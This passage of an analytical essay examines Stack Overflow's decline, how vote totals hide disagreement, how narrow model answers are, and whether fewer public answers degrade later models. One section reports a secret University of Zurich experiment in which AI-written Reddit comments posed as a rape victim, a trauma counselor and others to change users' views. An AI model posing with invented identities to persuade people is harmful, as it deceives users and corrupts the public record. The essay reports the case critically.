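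Other collections of open problems give a rough idea of how often models can solve them. *OEIS Open* (2026) took 492 unproved conjectures about number sequences and allowed each model $50 per conjecture. Three models each resolved between 22% and 30% of them. OpenAI's Astra solved 14% of the 82 theoretical science problems in *OpenProblemBench* (2026), averaged over four evaluators. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, based on their difficulty and mathematical interest. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of these, and four other models solved none.

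The results vary so much because the problems differ. Some mathematicians have worked on Erdős's problems for decades, while many UQ questions have probably never had a specialist's full attention, so a 3% success rate looks too low for UQ. Even 5% would be 25 questions, and the real figure today could easily be several times the official ten. Nobody can confirm this without running the new models and finding people to check the answers.

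*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) criticizes UQ on these grounds and for the ambiguity of some of its questions. The paper favors problems that a computer can score. This is reasonable for mathematics, but it would exclude the questions about IBM and the book with the alien.

### Why such a test needs new questions

A model cannot have memorized an answer that nobody has found, but once somebody publishes a solution, later models may train on it. Collections of open problems therefore become less useful as tests over time. When *OpenFrontiers* (2026) rechecked an earlier version of its collection with 90 items, it moved four problems from the open list to the solved one and dropped an item from the solved list because its answer had already been in the literature.

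UQ has a reserve of more than 7,000 questions that passed the AI screening, so UQ will not run out of questions soon. But the reserve is old. The newest question in UQ's *All Questions* dates from June 2023, and only 14 of the 500 are from after ChatGPT's release, because the two-year rule left only about half a year of later questions to choose from. A test that keeps drawing on the reserve will measure little of how models handle software or subjects that have appeared since.

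New questions would arrive very slowly. About one in 390 of the unanswered questions passed both the rules and the AI screening. At that rate, the 969 questions Stack Overflow received in September 2026 would yield two or three candidates, even if all of them stayed unanswered. The same calculation for March 2014 gives about 530. Today's questions are harder on average, so a larger share might pass, but there are too few of them to make up the difference.

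The filters also depend on a busy site. In 2016, a question that thousands of people had read and nobody had answered in two years was probably hard. In 2026, such a question may be unanswered only because the people who could have answered it have left. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions may be unsolved for lack of attention. With fewer readers and voters, many good new questions will never reach the minimum number of views and votes.

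People are also needed to check the answers. Nie and colleagues thank two dozen Stack Exchange users for helping to verify answers to their own questions, some of which were many years old. Mathematicians could partly do without this help because they keep lists of open problems and have software that checks proofs. No such software exists for the roughly one hundred UQ questions outside science. If a question asks for the title of a book, for example, somebody has to ask the person who read it whether the model named the right one.

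## What is lost when disagreement is no longer written down in public?

A test could settle the dispute in the Berlin thread over whether the accepted answer causes wrong timestamps. Programmers also disagree when nobody is wrong. For example, storing times in universal time makes them easy to sort but requires converting them for display, while storing local times with their zones makes them easier to read but more awkward to compare. The better choice depends on what the program is for. Other disagreements are about values. If the order log also shows when each employee started work, two people can agree on every fact about the log and still disagree about whether the boss should read it.

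Automatic tests can catch some errors, but they help much less with rival methods and conflicts of values, where a developer needs to know the drawbacks of each option, or who objects and why.

### Where people wrote each kind down

The disagreements recorded on Stack Overflow were mostly about errors and rival methods, because the site's rules kept value conflicts out. The company repeated in *Good Subjective, Bad Subjective* (2010) that discussions, debates and opinions "should be closed as subjective", though a sister site called Programmers took some of them. Hampton, a moderator on the network's site for system administrators, later posted the wording of a slightly softer rule, under which questions could be closed as "primarily opinion-based". This rule accepted that good questions attract some expert opinion, but excluded questions whose answers would be almost entirely opinion. A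 question about which of two workable methods to choose could stay open under that rule if people argued from experience, but the question about the boss could not.

Some communities found a way around limits on opinion-based questions. According to *How opinion based is too opinion based*, a discussion on the network's site about academic life, users turned "Should X be Y?" into a question about the usual range of practice or the state of the debate. The answers then record that people disagree, without a vote on who is right.

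Stack Overflow opened opinion-based questions to all users only in February 2026, after most of the people who might have asked them had left. In the post announcing the change, the company also congratulates 21 users who earned the "Populist" badge that month. A user earns it when their answer scores more than twice as high as an accepted answer with a score above 10. The second answer in the Berlin thread would qualify, with 41 votes to 14. The number of badges is therefore a rough count of new cases where voters clearly overruled an asker, and 21 in a month is very few.

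People took conflicts of values mainly to Reddit. On r/AmItheAsshole, people describe something they did and strangers decide whether they were in the wrong. On r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue them out of it, and award a "delta" to anyone who succeeds. For *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) had a model classify 2,262 r/ChangeMyView posts and found that 44.7% were about values, 28.0% about facts and 27.3% about what somebody should do.

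Posting in Reddit's advice communities has not fallen as it has on Stack Overflow, so the public record of value conflicts is probably still growing. Most of the disagreement lost has been technical. Losing arguments about rival methods seems more serious than losing the rest, because a test can show that both methods work but not which one suits the person asking.

### What a vote total hides

Suppose 60% of voters prefer answer A to answer B. Voters may split about 60–40 in every subgroup, or they may form two equal groups, one favoring A 90–10 and the other favoring B 70–30, which also averages to 60% for A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A's lead in score is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of voters who prefer A.

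| Voters | Prefer A | A's lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60% | 0.41 |
| First group | 90% | 2.20 |
| Second group | 30% | −0.85 |

A developer who has only the total will train the preference model on a lead of 0.41 for A, whether the public is uniform or split into two groups. Reinforcement learning then pushes the assistant to give everyone A, which suits 60% of people. If the public is uniform, no other choice does better. With two groups, an assistant that gave A to the first and B to the second would suit 90% of the first group and 70% of the second, or 80% of people overall.

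Whether it should do that depends on the kind of disagreement. If the first group are programmers who know about the timestamp fault and the second are beginners who don't, everybody should get A. If both answers work but A is only worth the trouble in large programs, the assistant should ask how large the program is. If the groups differ over values, giving each its preferred answer would please more people, but it could also mean telling both sides what they already believe. The total doesn't show which case applies, though the comments under the answers might.

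A model's predictions can be ambiguous in a similar way. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) pointed out in *Scruples*, an early dataset from r/AmItheAsshole, that a predicted probability of 0.5 can mean a 50% chance that everyone will choose a verdict, or certainty that half of them will. They collected 32,766 stories with 626,714 verdicts and trained models to predict how likely each possible split of opinion was. For two verdicts, the model outputs two positive numbers, a and b, and the expected share for the first verdict is a / (a + b). The pairs (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give an expected share of 50%, but with (1, 1) every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, while with (50, 50) there is about a 95% chance that the share is between 40% and 60%.

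This distinguishes a model's uncertainty from division among the public. It cannot identify the two groups in the example, because the counts don't include who voted. Many of the counts are also small. The median story had eight verdicts, and eight verdicts from an evenly divided public would split 6–2 or more unevenly 29% of the time.

### Training and testing with the disagreement left in

Developers usually hire several annotators to label each item, then keep only the majority's label. Some researchers keep every label instead. *Perspectives in Play* (2025), for example, compares models trained on each annotator's own label with models trained on the majority's. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that they need more detailed labels and more computation, and that somebody still has to decide whose views to preserve. Some disagreements are also not worth keeping.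 *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) lists less interesting causes, such as ambiguous items and annotators who misunderstood the task or made little effort.

Tests can also reward a model for removing disagreement. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a way to check whether a model can stand in for human annotators, and warns that the standard version accepts a model that raises agreement, even by erasing real variation. In the 60–40 example, two voters picked at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that always chooses A agrees with a random voter 60% of the time, so it would score higher than a person while never expressing the view of the other 40%. The paper suggests testing each group separately or using an equivalence test.

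*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 31,250 human ratings of chatbot answers to open-ended questions, with 25 people judging each item. Preference models and AI judges matched the ratings less well on items where people's tastes differed, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. Researchers can see where this happens when they have 25 ratings per item, but many preference datasets have only one or two.

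### Can models reproduce the verdicts on r/AmItheAsshole?

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, tested whether models reproduce the way people's verdicts divide, not just the most common verdict. They began with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. A model retold each story without the forum's jargon, and they discarded any version that the model still recognized as coming from the forum. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, about 32 each. Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had.

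For the best single models, the share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by an average of 25 percentage points. Pooling the models reduced the gap to 22 points. The models came close to the human share where people nearly all agreed, but the GPT models were off by about 34 points where people were evenly divided, often because they kept giving the same verdict, usually "acceptable".

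The measure partly produces this pattern, because a model that always sides with the majority will be 5 points off when people split 95–5 and 45 points off when they split 55–45. The pattern is weak evidence that the models give bad advice, since it isn't obvious that an adviser should change its verdict each time somebody asks. It is much better evidence against using their answers in place of the thread.

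The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most-cited values made up 81.6% of all the values in their explanations, while people's top ten made up 35.2% of theirs. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Nine of the ten values were the same on both lists, so the models mostly lacked the less common considerations. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon and Centa Strahovnik, 2026) reported a related problem in 500 moral cases, where models often reached the majority's verdict but gave different weight to grounds such as harm, respect and promise-keeping.

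Russo and colleagues gave models values that people tend to cite on each topic, which improved the match between the models and people by 64.3%. So the narrowness is partly fixable, but the fix relies on a collection of human reasons.

Readers can use a record of disagreement without any model. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked 2,159 people to judge dilemmas from the same forum, then to judge them again. Between the two rounds, some people saw how the forum's users had split. They changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9% of cases, compared with 5.3% for people who saw nothing about others' views. Seeing the split also made some people more confident. A chatbot that gives one verdict leaves this information out unless somebody asks for it. The same influence may affect the forum's own totals, because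 users can read earlier verdicts before writing theirs.

### What a delta measures

A delta is unusual because the person who held the opinion decides whether the argument worked. According to *Change My View?* (2026), a delta can mean a complete reversal, a modified position or just a conceded point.

OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, from January 2025, describes a persuasion test built from the forum's posts. Models wrote replies to the posts, and human evaluators gave 3,000 ratings, scoring the models' replies and existing human ones from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness. A reply from one of the better models had roughly an 80–90% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen human reply. The evaluators did not hold the opinions being challenged, so the test measures whether a reply looks persuasive to an onlooker.

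Chen, Chen and Li used the deltas to pair 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts, and asked eight models whether each reply would change the poster's mind. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right 58.9% of the time and the worst 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. People were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new material, while models favored replies that stayed close to the original post.

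Predicting what will persuade a particular stranger is hard for anyone, so the models' low scores don't mean much without human scores to compare them with. But the models' predictions agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters' decisions. If those decisions were just unpredictable, the models would have had no particular reason to make the same mistakes, so they probably share a way of judging persuasiveness that differs from people's.

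### Are model answers really less varied?

Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. They measured similarity by converting each answer into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8, while answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers. For example, when asked for a metaphor about time, most of them compared it to a river.

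Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that answers to the same question will always resemble each other more than answers to different questions. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8 for similarity. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) gives an example of two answers whose similarity the program scored at 0.852 and human raters scored at only 2 out of 5. Schaeffer and colleagues also note that the original study had no human answers for comparison, and show that better prompts increase variety. Yet some narrowness survives the criticism, since the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, and 80.5% of the metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from newer models mentioned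 a river.

Studies that compare models with people are more useful here. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), people and models answered a survey question about how drone operators should handle personal data. Model-written answers had an average similarity of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for human ones. Part of the gap may come from length, since the typical model answer covered four themes in 31 words and the typical human answer covered one theme in 12 words. People also asked for their data to be deleted more often, in 29.6% of answers compared with 11.1% for models. When an answer covers every theme, it is harder to tell which one matters most to the writer.

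Numerical answers can be compared without measuring similarity between texts. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco asked 500 people and 26 models the same 25 questions about legal reasonableness, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but varied less, even though the researchers had removed extreme answers from both groups. The models' answers were also closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. The researchers call these findings initial, but they are consistent with a result in *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), where models' ratings of feelings across cultures correlated at 0.72 with each other and only 0.47 with people's.

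### AI-written arguments on the forums

If model answers are narrower than human ones, AI-written posts could narrow a forum's record without reducing its post count. There was little sign of this in debate communities through 2024. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, searched 51 Reddit communities for AI-written comments from 2022 to 2024. The detected share reached nearly 9% in some communities in some months, but never exceeded 1.28% in discussion communities, including r/ChangeMyView. They counted only long comments that their detector rated almost certain to be AI-written, so the true share was probably higher.

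Such small percentages are hard to interpret. The detector in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) wrongly flags 1.70% of human posts on Reddit, more than the share it flagged there before ChatGPT existed. Ibrahim and Zaki avoided this problem by comparing changes in advice communities with changes in hobby ones. They scored 223,775 comments and found no greater rise in AI text in the advice communities through November 2025. This method would not reveal an equal rise in both, however, and none of these studies covers 2026.

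Detectors also work less well when somebody is trying to blend in. In April 2025, r/ChangeMyView's moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments there for months. The accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm and could not have run the study openly. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but judged the risks minimal.

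The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, and success rates of 17% to 18% for two versions of the AI, against about 3% for people. But 137 out of 1,783 is 7.7%, so the higher rates may leave out some of the comments or count threads instead. Even 7.7% is more than twice the human rate, but outsiders cannot properly check either figure because the researchers decided not to publish.

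The experiment's few thousand comments hardly change an archive of this size, but it matters that users reportedly did not notice them. In a dispute over values, people often argue from their own lives, and a reader who learns that a survivor's story was invented has reason to discount the next one. Some of the 137 deltas may record people changing their minds because of invented experiences. *I understand your perspective* (2026) avoids the problem by using only discussions from before 2016, with 1,260,266 comments in the full collection. This guarantees human authors but leaves out every argument about later events.

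### Who was disagreeing?

One reply to worries about losing these records is that they never represented the public, which is largely true. *Change My View?* cautions that the forum's users chose to take part in good-faith debate in English, and that issues from outside the West are underrepresented. Few commenters on r/AmItheAsshole state their age or gender, so Russo and colleagues had to guess these details for the rest from the other communities where they posted. A tiny minority of Stack Overflow's visitors wrote its answers.

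In the split-vote example, if the group that favors A by 90–10 supplies 80% of the voters, A gets 78% of the total vote. If that group supplies only 10%, A gets 36% and loses, although nobody has changed their mind. B wins whenever the group makes up less than a third of the voters. A forum's total therefore can't show which side the wider public favors without information about who voted. Purpose-built datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment address this by recording information about the people who give the judgments.

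The unrepresentativeness of forum users matters less when forums are used as collections of reasons. A commenter who explains why two hours' notice from a landlord is no use to somebody on night shifts has raised an objection, however unusual that commenter is. Replacing the forum with model answers would not obviously bring in more of the people it left out, since the model answers that Patel and colleagues collected leaned toward those of white, male, older and more educated respondents.

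## Does a smaller public supply make later models worse?

Worries about the decline of Stack Overflow often come down to a loop with four steps:

1. AI models learn from answers that people post in public.
2. People take their questions to those models and stop posting.
3. The world keeps changing, and models that learned from old answers go out of date.
4. By then so few people are left on the forum that going back to it is no use.

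Each person could make a sensible choice at every step, and everyone could still end up worse off. People have clearly stopped posting on Stack Overflow, but it is much less clear that this makes models go out of date. Unless it does, the loop does not harm later models.

### A chatbot and a forum compete for users

*Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2024) presents a small mathematical model of the feedback loop between chatbot use and the supply of public training data. Braess's paradox comes from traffic planning, where adding a road to a network can make journeys slower. The paper applies the same idea to chatbots, whose introduction can leave users worse off.

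In each round, every user takes their questions either to the chatbot or to a forum. In the main example, the two are worth this much to a user:

chatbot's usefulness = 3 × 0.5^(rounds since its last training)

forum's usefulness = share of users who are on the forum

A freshly trained chatbot is therefore three times as useful as a forum that everybody uses, but it loses half its value with each round that passes without retraining. The forum is worth 1 when everyone is there and 0.05 when 5% are. Users choose by a formula called softmax, which compares how useful the two were in the previous round:

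share choosing the chatbot = e^c / (e^c + e^f)

Here c is the chatbot's usefulness and f is the forum's. This is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula, so a one-point lead in usefulness attracts 73% of users.

Suppose everyone starts on the chatbot and the company never retrains it. In round two, users compare a chatbot worth 3 with an empty forum worth 0, and 95% choose the chatbot. It is now worth only 1.5, so the average user gets 0.95 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 1.43. Without the chatbot, everyone would get 1 from the forum in every round. The formulas give these figures for the first seven rounds:

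| Round | Share using the chatbot | Chatbot's usefulness | Forum's usefulness | Average per user | Running total | Total with the forum alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 95% | 1.50 | 0.05 | 1.43 | 4.43 | 2 |
| 3 | 81% | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 5.07 | 3 |
| 4 | 64% | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 5.45 | 4 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 5.79 | 5 |
| 6 | 42% | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 6.16 | 6 |
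| 7 | 38% | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 6.56 | 7 |

In round three, users are already worse off than they would have been on the forum, but the chatbot's early lead keeps its running total above the forum's through round six.

In this example, people do go back to the forum, and 62% of them are there by round seven. The average stays low because, under softmax, some people still choose the worse option. If the rounds continue, about a third of users keep choosing a chatbot that is worth almost nothing, which also leaves the forum with a third fewer users than it could have. The average then settles near 0.43.

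People get stuck only if they choose between the forum and the chatbot more carefully, for example by always picking whichever was better last time. If an empty forum is worth 0 and an old chatbot is always worth slightly more, nobody ever goes back to the forum, and the company has no reason to pay for retraining. Taitler and Ben-Porat use this case to prove that the loss to users has no upper limit. The proof assumes that an empty forum is worthless, but Stack Overflow still has an archive of 24 million questions.

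Retraining reverses the result. If the company in the main example retrains in every round, the average settles at about 2.85, nearly three times what the forum alone would provide. Training costs money, so the company profits most over 20 rounds by retraining in only seven, which still leaves users better off than the forum alone would. With other numbers, the most profitable plan involves so little retraining that users end up worse off, which is the paradox in the title.

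This example is hard to apply to Stack Overflow because the chatbot's usefulness depends only on the time since its last training. Retraining restores its usefulness to 3 even if the forum has been almost empty for years. The example therefore describes a company that does not retrain its chatbot often enough, and it omits the feedback in which a lack of new answers makes retraining less effective. Companies seem unlikely to neglect retraining while several of them compete to release new models every few months.

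Models could also be retrained too often. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI system that learns from people's beliefs while people learn from the system. If the system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves people's eventual beliefs, but some weightings do if it updates slowly enough. Frequent retraining is therefore a less dependable remedy if the new material mostly repeats what an earlier model told people.

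### Public knowledge as a by-product

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) treat public knowledge as a by-product of people solving their own problems. In their example, a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants a working system. A clear explanation on Stack Overflow would help many other programmers but bring the engineer very little.

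In their mathematical model, a person's effort produces knowledge about their own case and adds a little to everyone's general knowledge. A good decision requires both, so knowledge of the case is worth nothing by itself. For example, a doctor who has examined a patient closely but doesn't understand the disease can't treat it. When AI gives advice about individual cases, people make less effort and so add less to general knowledge.

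That stock also loses value as the world changes. If X is the precision of general knowledge this period, then

next period's X = 1 / (s + 1 / (X + k × n × e))

where e is each person's effort, n is the number of people who pool what they learn, k is how much a unit of effort adds, and s is how fast the world changes. With no effort at all, X becomes X / (1 + sX), which is always smaller than X, and general knowledge slowly disappears.

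Whether this happens depends on how sharply people cut their effort when it becomes less worthwhile. Economists call this the elasticity of effort. With an elasticity of 1, a 10% fall in the benefit of additional effort reduces effort by 10%. With an elasticity of 4, it reduces effort by 34%.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that an elasticity of 4 separates recovery from continued decline. When general knowledge (X) is scarce, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², so if X halves, maintaining it takes a quarter of the effort. The effort people choose is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. With an elasticity of 2, effort only halves, which is more than enough, and knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

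Below 4, more accurate AI lowers the level at which general knowledge settles but doesn't eliminate it. Above 4, general knowledge disappears from any starting point if the AI's accuracy passes a certain threshold. With less accurate AI, general knowledge disappears only if the initial stock is too small.

In this model, better pooling always leaves people better off and makes collapse less likely, because the same effort adds more to the common stock when more people share what they learn. A programmer who solves a problem in a private chat may work as hard as before but no longer contributes to that stock, so the decline of public forums is harmful even if nobody puts in less effort. The protection from pooling grows slowly, however. For very large pools, the AI accuracy that society can tolerate rises with the logarithm of the number of people, so going from ten million people to a hundred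 million adds only as much as going from one million to ten million.

### Objections to the collapse result

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that nobody has measured the elasticity their result depends on. They expect it to vary a lot, since physicians and engineers have licenses, legal liability and reputations to protect, and don't stop learning just because a machine answers well. The 99% fall in questions on Stack Overflow doesn't provide an estimate, because it measures how much people share in public, not how hard they work on their problems.

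They also object to the assumption, in the main version of the model, that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, has predicted protein structures that are available to every biologist. AI could also help the engineer turn a bug fix into a readable public explanation. The objection seems right, and it has become stronger now that models resolve open mathematical conjectures. Acemoglu and colleagues partly address it in an extension where AI produces some general knowledge. The stock of knowledge can still fall to a low level in that version, but not to zero.

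In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, the literary scholar Hollis Robbins objects instead that everyone in the model contributes to public knowledge only by accident. Human societies also include experienced people, such as grandmothers, whose main activity is passing on knowledge, and AI advice doesn't remove their reason for doing it. Even a few such people would keep general knowledge from reaching zero, although it could still get stuck at a low level. Among programmers, the people who maintain a library (a package of reusable code) and write its manual fit this description well. Stack Overflow's most established answerers fit it less well, since Kenny Ching found them leaving at a growing rate.

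In the main version, the AI's accuracy is also fixed, so it doesn't fall when general knowledge does. People end up with excellent advice about their own case but too little understanding to use it. Kallel and El Louadi call declining AI advice the theory's "most distinctive" prediction, but these equations don't produce it. Like Taitler and Ben-Porat's example, they leave out any effect of missing public answers on a newly trained model, so evidence for that effect has to come from measurements.

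### How much text is missing?

Even at its height, Stack Overflow produced very little text by the standards of AI training. A rough estimate in tokens (word fragments) combines the site's own figures for 2015, one of its busiest years, with guesses about post length that account for code.

| Posts in 2015 | Number | Assumed tokens each | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2.5 million | 400 | 1.0 billion |
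| Answers | 3.2 million | 300 | 1.0 billion |
| Comments | 10 million | 50 | 0.5 billion |

Stack Overflow's posts from its busiest year total about 2.5 billion tokens. Motif 3's developers trained it on 12.5 trillion tokens, so that year's posts would make up 0.02% of the training text. Even if the posts were four times as long as assumed, the share would be below 0.1%. All the questions and answers in the archive come to roughly 20 billion tokens, or 0.16% of the training text.

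If the site's 969 new questions in September 2026 had drawn answers at the old rate, the questions and answers together would have come to about 0.8 million tokens, or about six novels' worth of text. No developer will run short of text because of the decline.

The threads' share of training tokens probably understates how much they matter. A developer can show a model the same text several times or save it for late in training, as the Allen Institute for AI did with Stack Exchange threads. A single comment can also contain a warning that appears nowhere else. If the decline makes models worse, it will be because they lack particular facts and judgments, most likely about recently changed software.

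### Tests on software that has changed

The largest such test is *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026), which has about 125,000 items built from 29 versions of three popular Python libraries. Some functions stayed the same in every version, while others were added, removed or changed. The models had to fill in a missing function call in real code, name a function from its description, or recall which inputs a function takes.

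OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 on unchanged functions and 86.1 on changing ones. For all the models, the gap tended to be widest in the newest versions.

Cipollone and colleagues conclude that the gap depends on how much code using each version had accumulated by the time of training. Training cutoffs alone don't explain it, because GPT-5.5's data runs to December 2025, later than every version in the test, and the gap still grew toward the newest releases. Scores on unchanged functions from the same releases stayed flat.

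This is the best evidence for the feared loop because it suggests that models do worse on things people have written less about. But the researchers inferred the role of accumulated code without varying the amount of it. The test also can't isolate the effect of Stack Overflow, because the material is mostly code in software projects, which programmers keep producing whether or not anybody posts on the site. A function that changed last month would have few examples even if the site were as busy as in 2014.

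The scoring may also exaggerate the practical harm. For most items, the answer had to match the name of the original function exactly. When models failed, they often chose another real function from the same library, and some of those would presumably have worked. Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *GitChameleon 2.0* by running the code, noting that a correct solution may use different functions from the expected one.

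### Can a manual replace the missing answers?

A model doesn't need to have learned about a change to a software library if it can read about it when someone asks. Library developers publish manuals and lists of changes, which don't depend on volunteers at Stack Overflow.

Misra and colleagues gave models 328 programming problems that each required a particular version of a library. GPT-4.1 solved 48.5% by itself, 58.5% when given relevant pages from the manuals, and 63.4% when it could see the error from a failed test and try again. These are old results for an old model, which had probably seen those versions in training, but they suggest that running the code can be at least as helpful as reading the manual.

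*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes that library developers made after December 2023, which the models were unlikely to have learned about. Of the programs that tried to use a change, 42.55% ran successfully when the model was given only a short note describing it, compared with 66.36% when it was given the full manual entry. Asking models to check their own work raised the success rate by about 11 points. The models were small or old, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, so the remaining failures are a poor guide to how a leading model would perform today.

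More recent results support the same conclusion. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a system that looks up a library's documentation and checks the generated code against it. On 300 tasks, the system improved correctness for all five models, and stronger models such as GPT-5 needed fewer rounds of correction.

Manuals help models much more when they include code examples. *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026) cites an experiment in which Chen and colleagues (not the group that studied r/ChangeMyView) gave models documentation for 1,017 functions from less common Python libraries. Accuracy was between 0.66 and 0.82 with the full documentation, and between 0.22 and 0.39 without the code examples. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) similarly reports that retrieved examples helped most when the documentation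 explained what code should do without showing how to do it.

Stack Overflow answers were full of worked examples, so losing them could matter for libraries with thin manuals. But examples can also come from the library's own tests and the projects that use it. Companies' private libraries are a useful comparison because they never had any public threads. In *To See is Not to Master* (2026), finding examples of how such libraries had been used improved results on all 16 measures, and training the model specifically for the library improved them further. A company can evidently teach a model about software that nobody discusses in public, at least if it has the code and is willing to pay for the training.

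### A model has to know that it should look

Documentation only helps if the model consults it. Cipollone and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool to use on 16,444 items about one library, each stating the exact version, but it never used the tool. Stating the version hardly improved any model's accuracy, though a short description of the missing function added 10 to 20 points. Part of that gain must come from the description clarifying what the code was supposed to do, so not all of it can be counted as a benefit of looking things up.

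Real programming assistants also seem to read manuals rarely. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) examined 557 work sessions in which AI agents wrote software. Of the 3,033 times an agent read or wrote documentation, only about 40 (1.3%) involved the reference pages for a library's functions. Most involved instruction files and working notes meant for the agents themselves. Only 7.5% of the agents' documentation lookups followed a failure. The agents may already have known most of what they needed, so these counts don't show that failing to check the documentation led to mistakes.

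The risk is greatest when outdated code still runs. If a library's developers have removed a function, the program stops with an error, which the agent can read and use to look for a replacement. If the old function still works but has a fault, nothing prompts the agent to look. The Berlin programmer's `utcnow()` had such a fault. It returned a time that matched the logs, and the timestamp error would appear only later. In that story, a stranger noticed the problem and wrote a comment. This sort of warning is the hardest to replace with a manual or an error message.

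### Models improved while the supply dried up

Models became much better at programming while new questions on Stack Overflow nearly disappeared. If models depended heavily on new forum answers, the damage should have appeared first in programming.

Later models even got better at handling software that changes. In the test by Cipollone and colleagues, the older GPT-5.1 scored 83.8 on unchanged functions and 71.6 on changing ones, a gap of 12.2 points, while GPT-5.5's gap was 6.2 points. Newer training data probably explains some of this improvement, but the newest part of that data covers a year when hardly anyone was posting on Stack Overflow. Retraining evidently still worked with the forum nearly empty, as Taitler and Ben-Porat's example assumes.

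Similarly, in mathematics, models have resolved many open conjectures about number sequences. They could not have learned those proofs from a forum, because the proofs did not exist yet.

Kallel and El Louadi propose a test. The prediction of decline is wrong if AI advice does not get worse in heavily affected fields over a period long enough for the loss of public knowledge to matter. They don't say how long that period is. Programming is among the fields where people use AI most, and almost four years after ChatGPT's release the advice is far better than it was. The loop could still be real if the archive is masking the damage until most of the software in use is newer than the archive. This becomes less plausible with each new generation of models that does well on new software.

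Models improved quickly at programming and mathematics despite a lack of new public answers, which makes the strong version of the loop very hard to believe for those two fields. The missing threads might still have made models better, and developers may have spent a lot of money on substitutes.

### Fields where nothing checks the answer

Programming and mathematics have an advantage over most subjects because a computer can run a program or check a formal proof. These checks provide verifiable rewards in training and expose outdated knowledge. A program that calls a removed function fails immediately, but outdated advice about how to organize a project or treat an employee reads just as well as current advice.

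Human judgments are probably more useful in such cases, as they were for summaries in Askell and colleagues' early experiments. Success in programming and mathematics therefore doesn't show that models can do without new human judgments about everything else.

A decline in a model's judgment would also be harder to notice. To check whether its advice is still reasonable, a developer needs people who know the subject and are willing to explain the advice's flaws. If fewer of them write down their objections, the developer has less material for training and testing the model. The model could keep scoring well on old questions while its advice about newer situations got worse.

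There are two reasons not to worry too much about this. The supply of public arguments about values has held up much better than the supply of programming answers, and arguments often last longer than technical facts. A 2016 argument about whether an employer should read an employee's messages may still be good, whereas a 2016 answer about a Python function may be wrong.

Neither reason applies to expert judgment about new technology. Suppose a software library released in 2026 offers two ways to store times. Both pass every test, and the manual explains how each works. After a year, programmers who have used them in large projects will know which one causes trouble when a company opens an office in another country. In the past, one of them might well have explained this on Stack Overflow, and someone else might have argued for the other method in a comment. Now they may tell only a colleague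 or a chatbot.

A model can work out some of these drawbacks, and a very capable one might find more than the programmers do. To measure how much models miss, researchers could ask them to choose between methods in recently released software, then have people who have used both methods for a year grade the models' reasons. The tests described here mostly measure whether a model can name the right function or write code that runs, so scores on all of them could improve steadily while models' advice on which method to choose lagged.

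## Can chat logs, hired experts and purpose-built datasets replace public answers?

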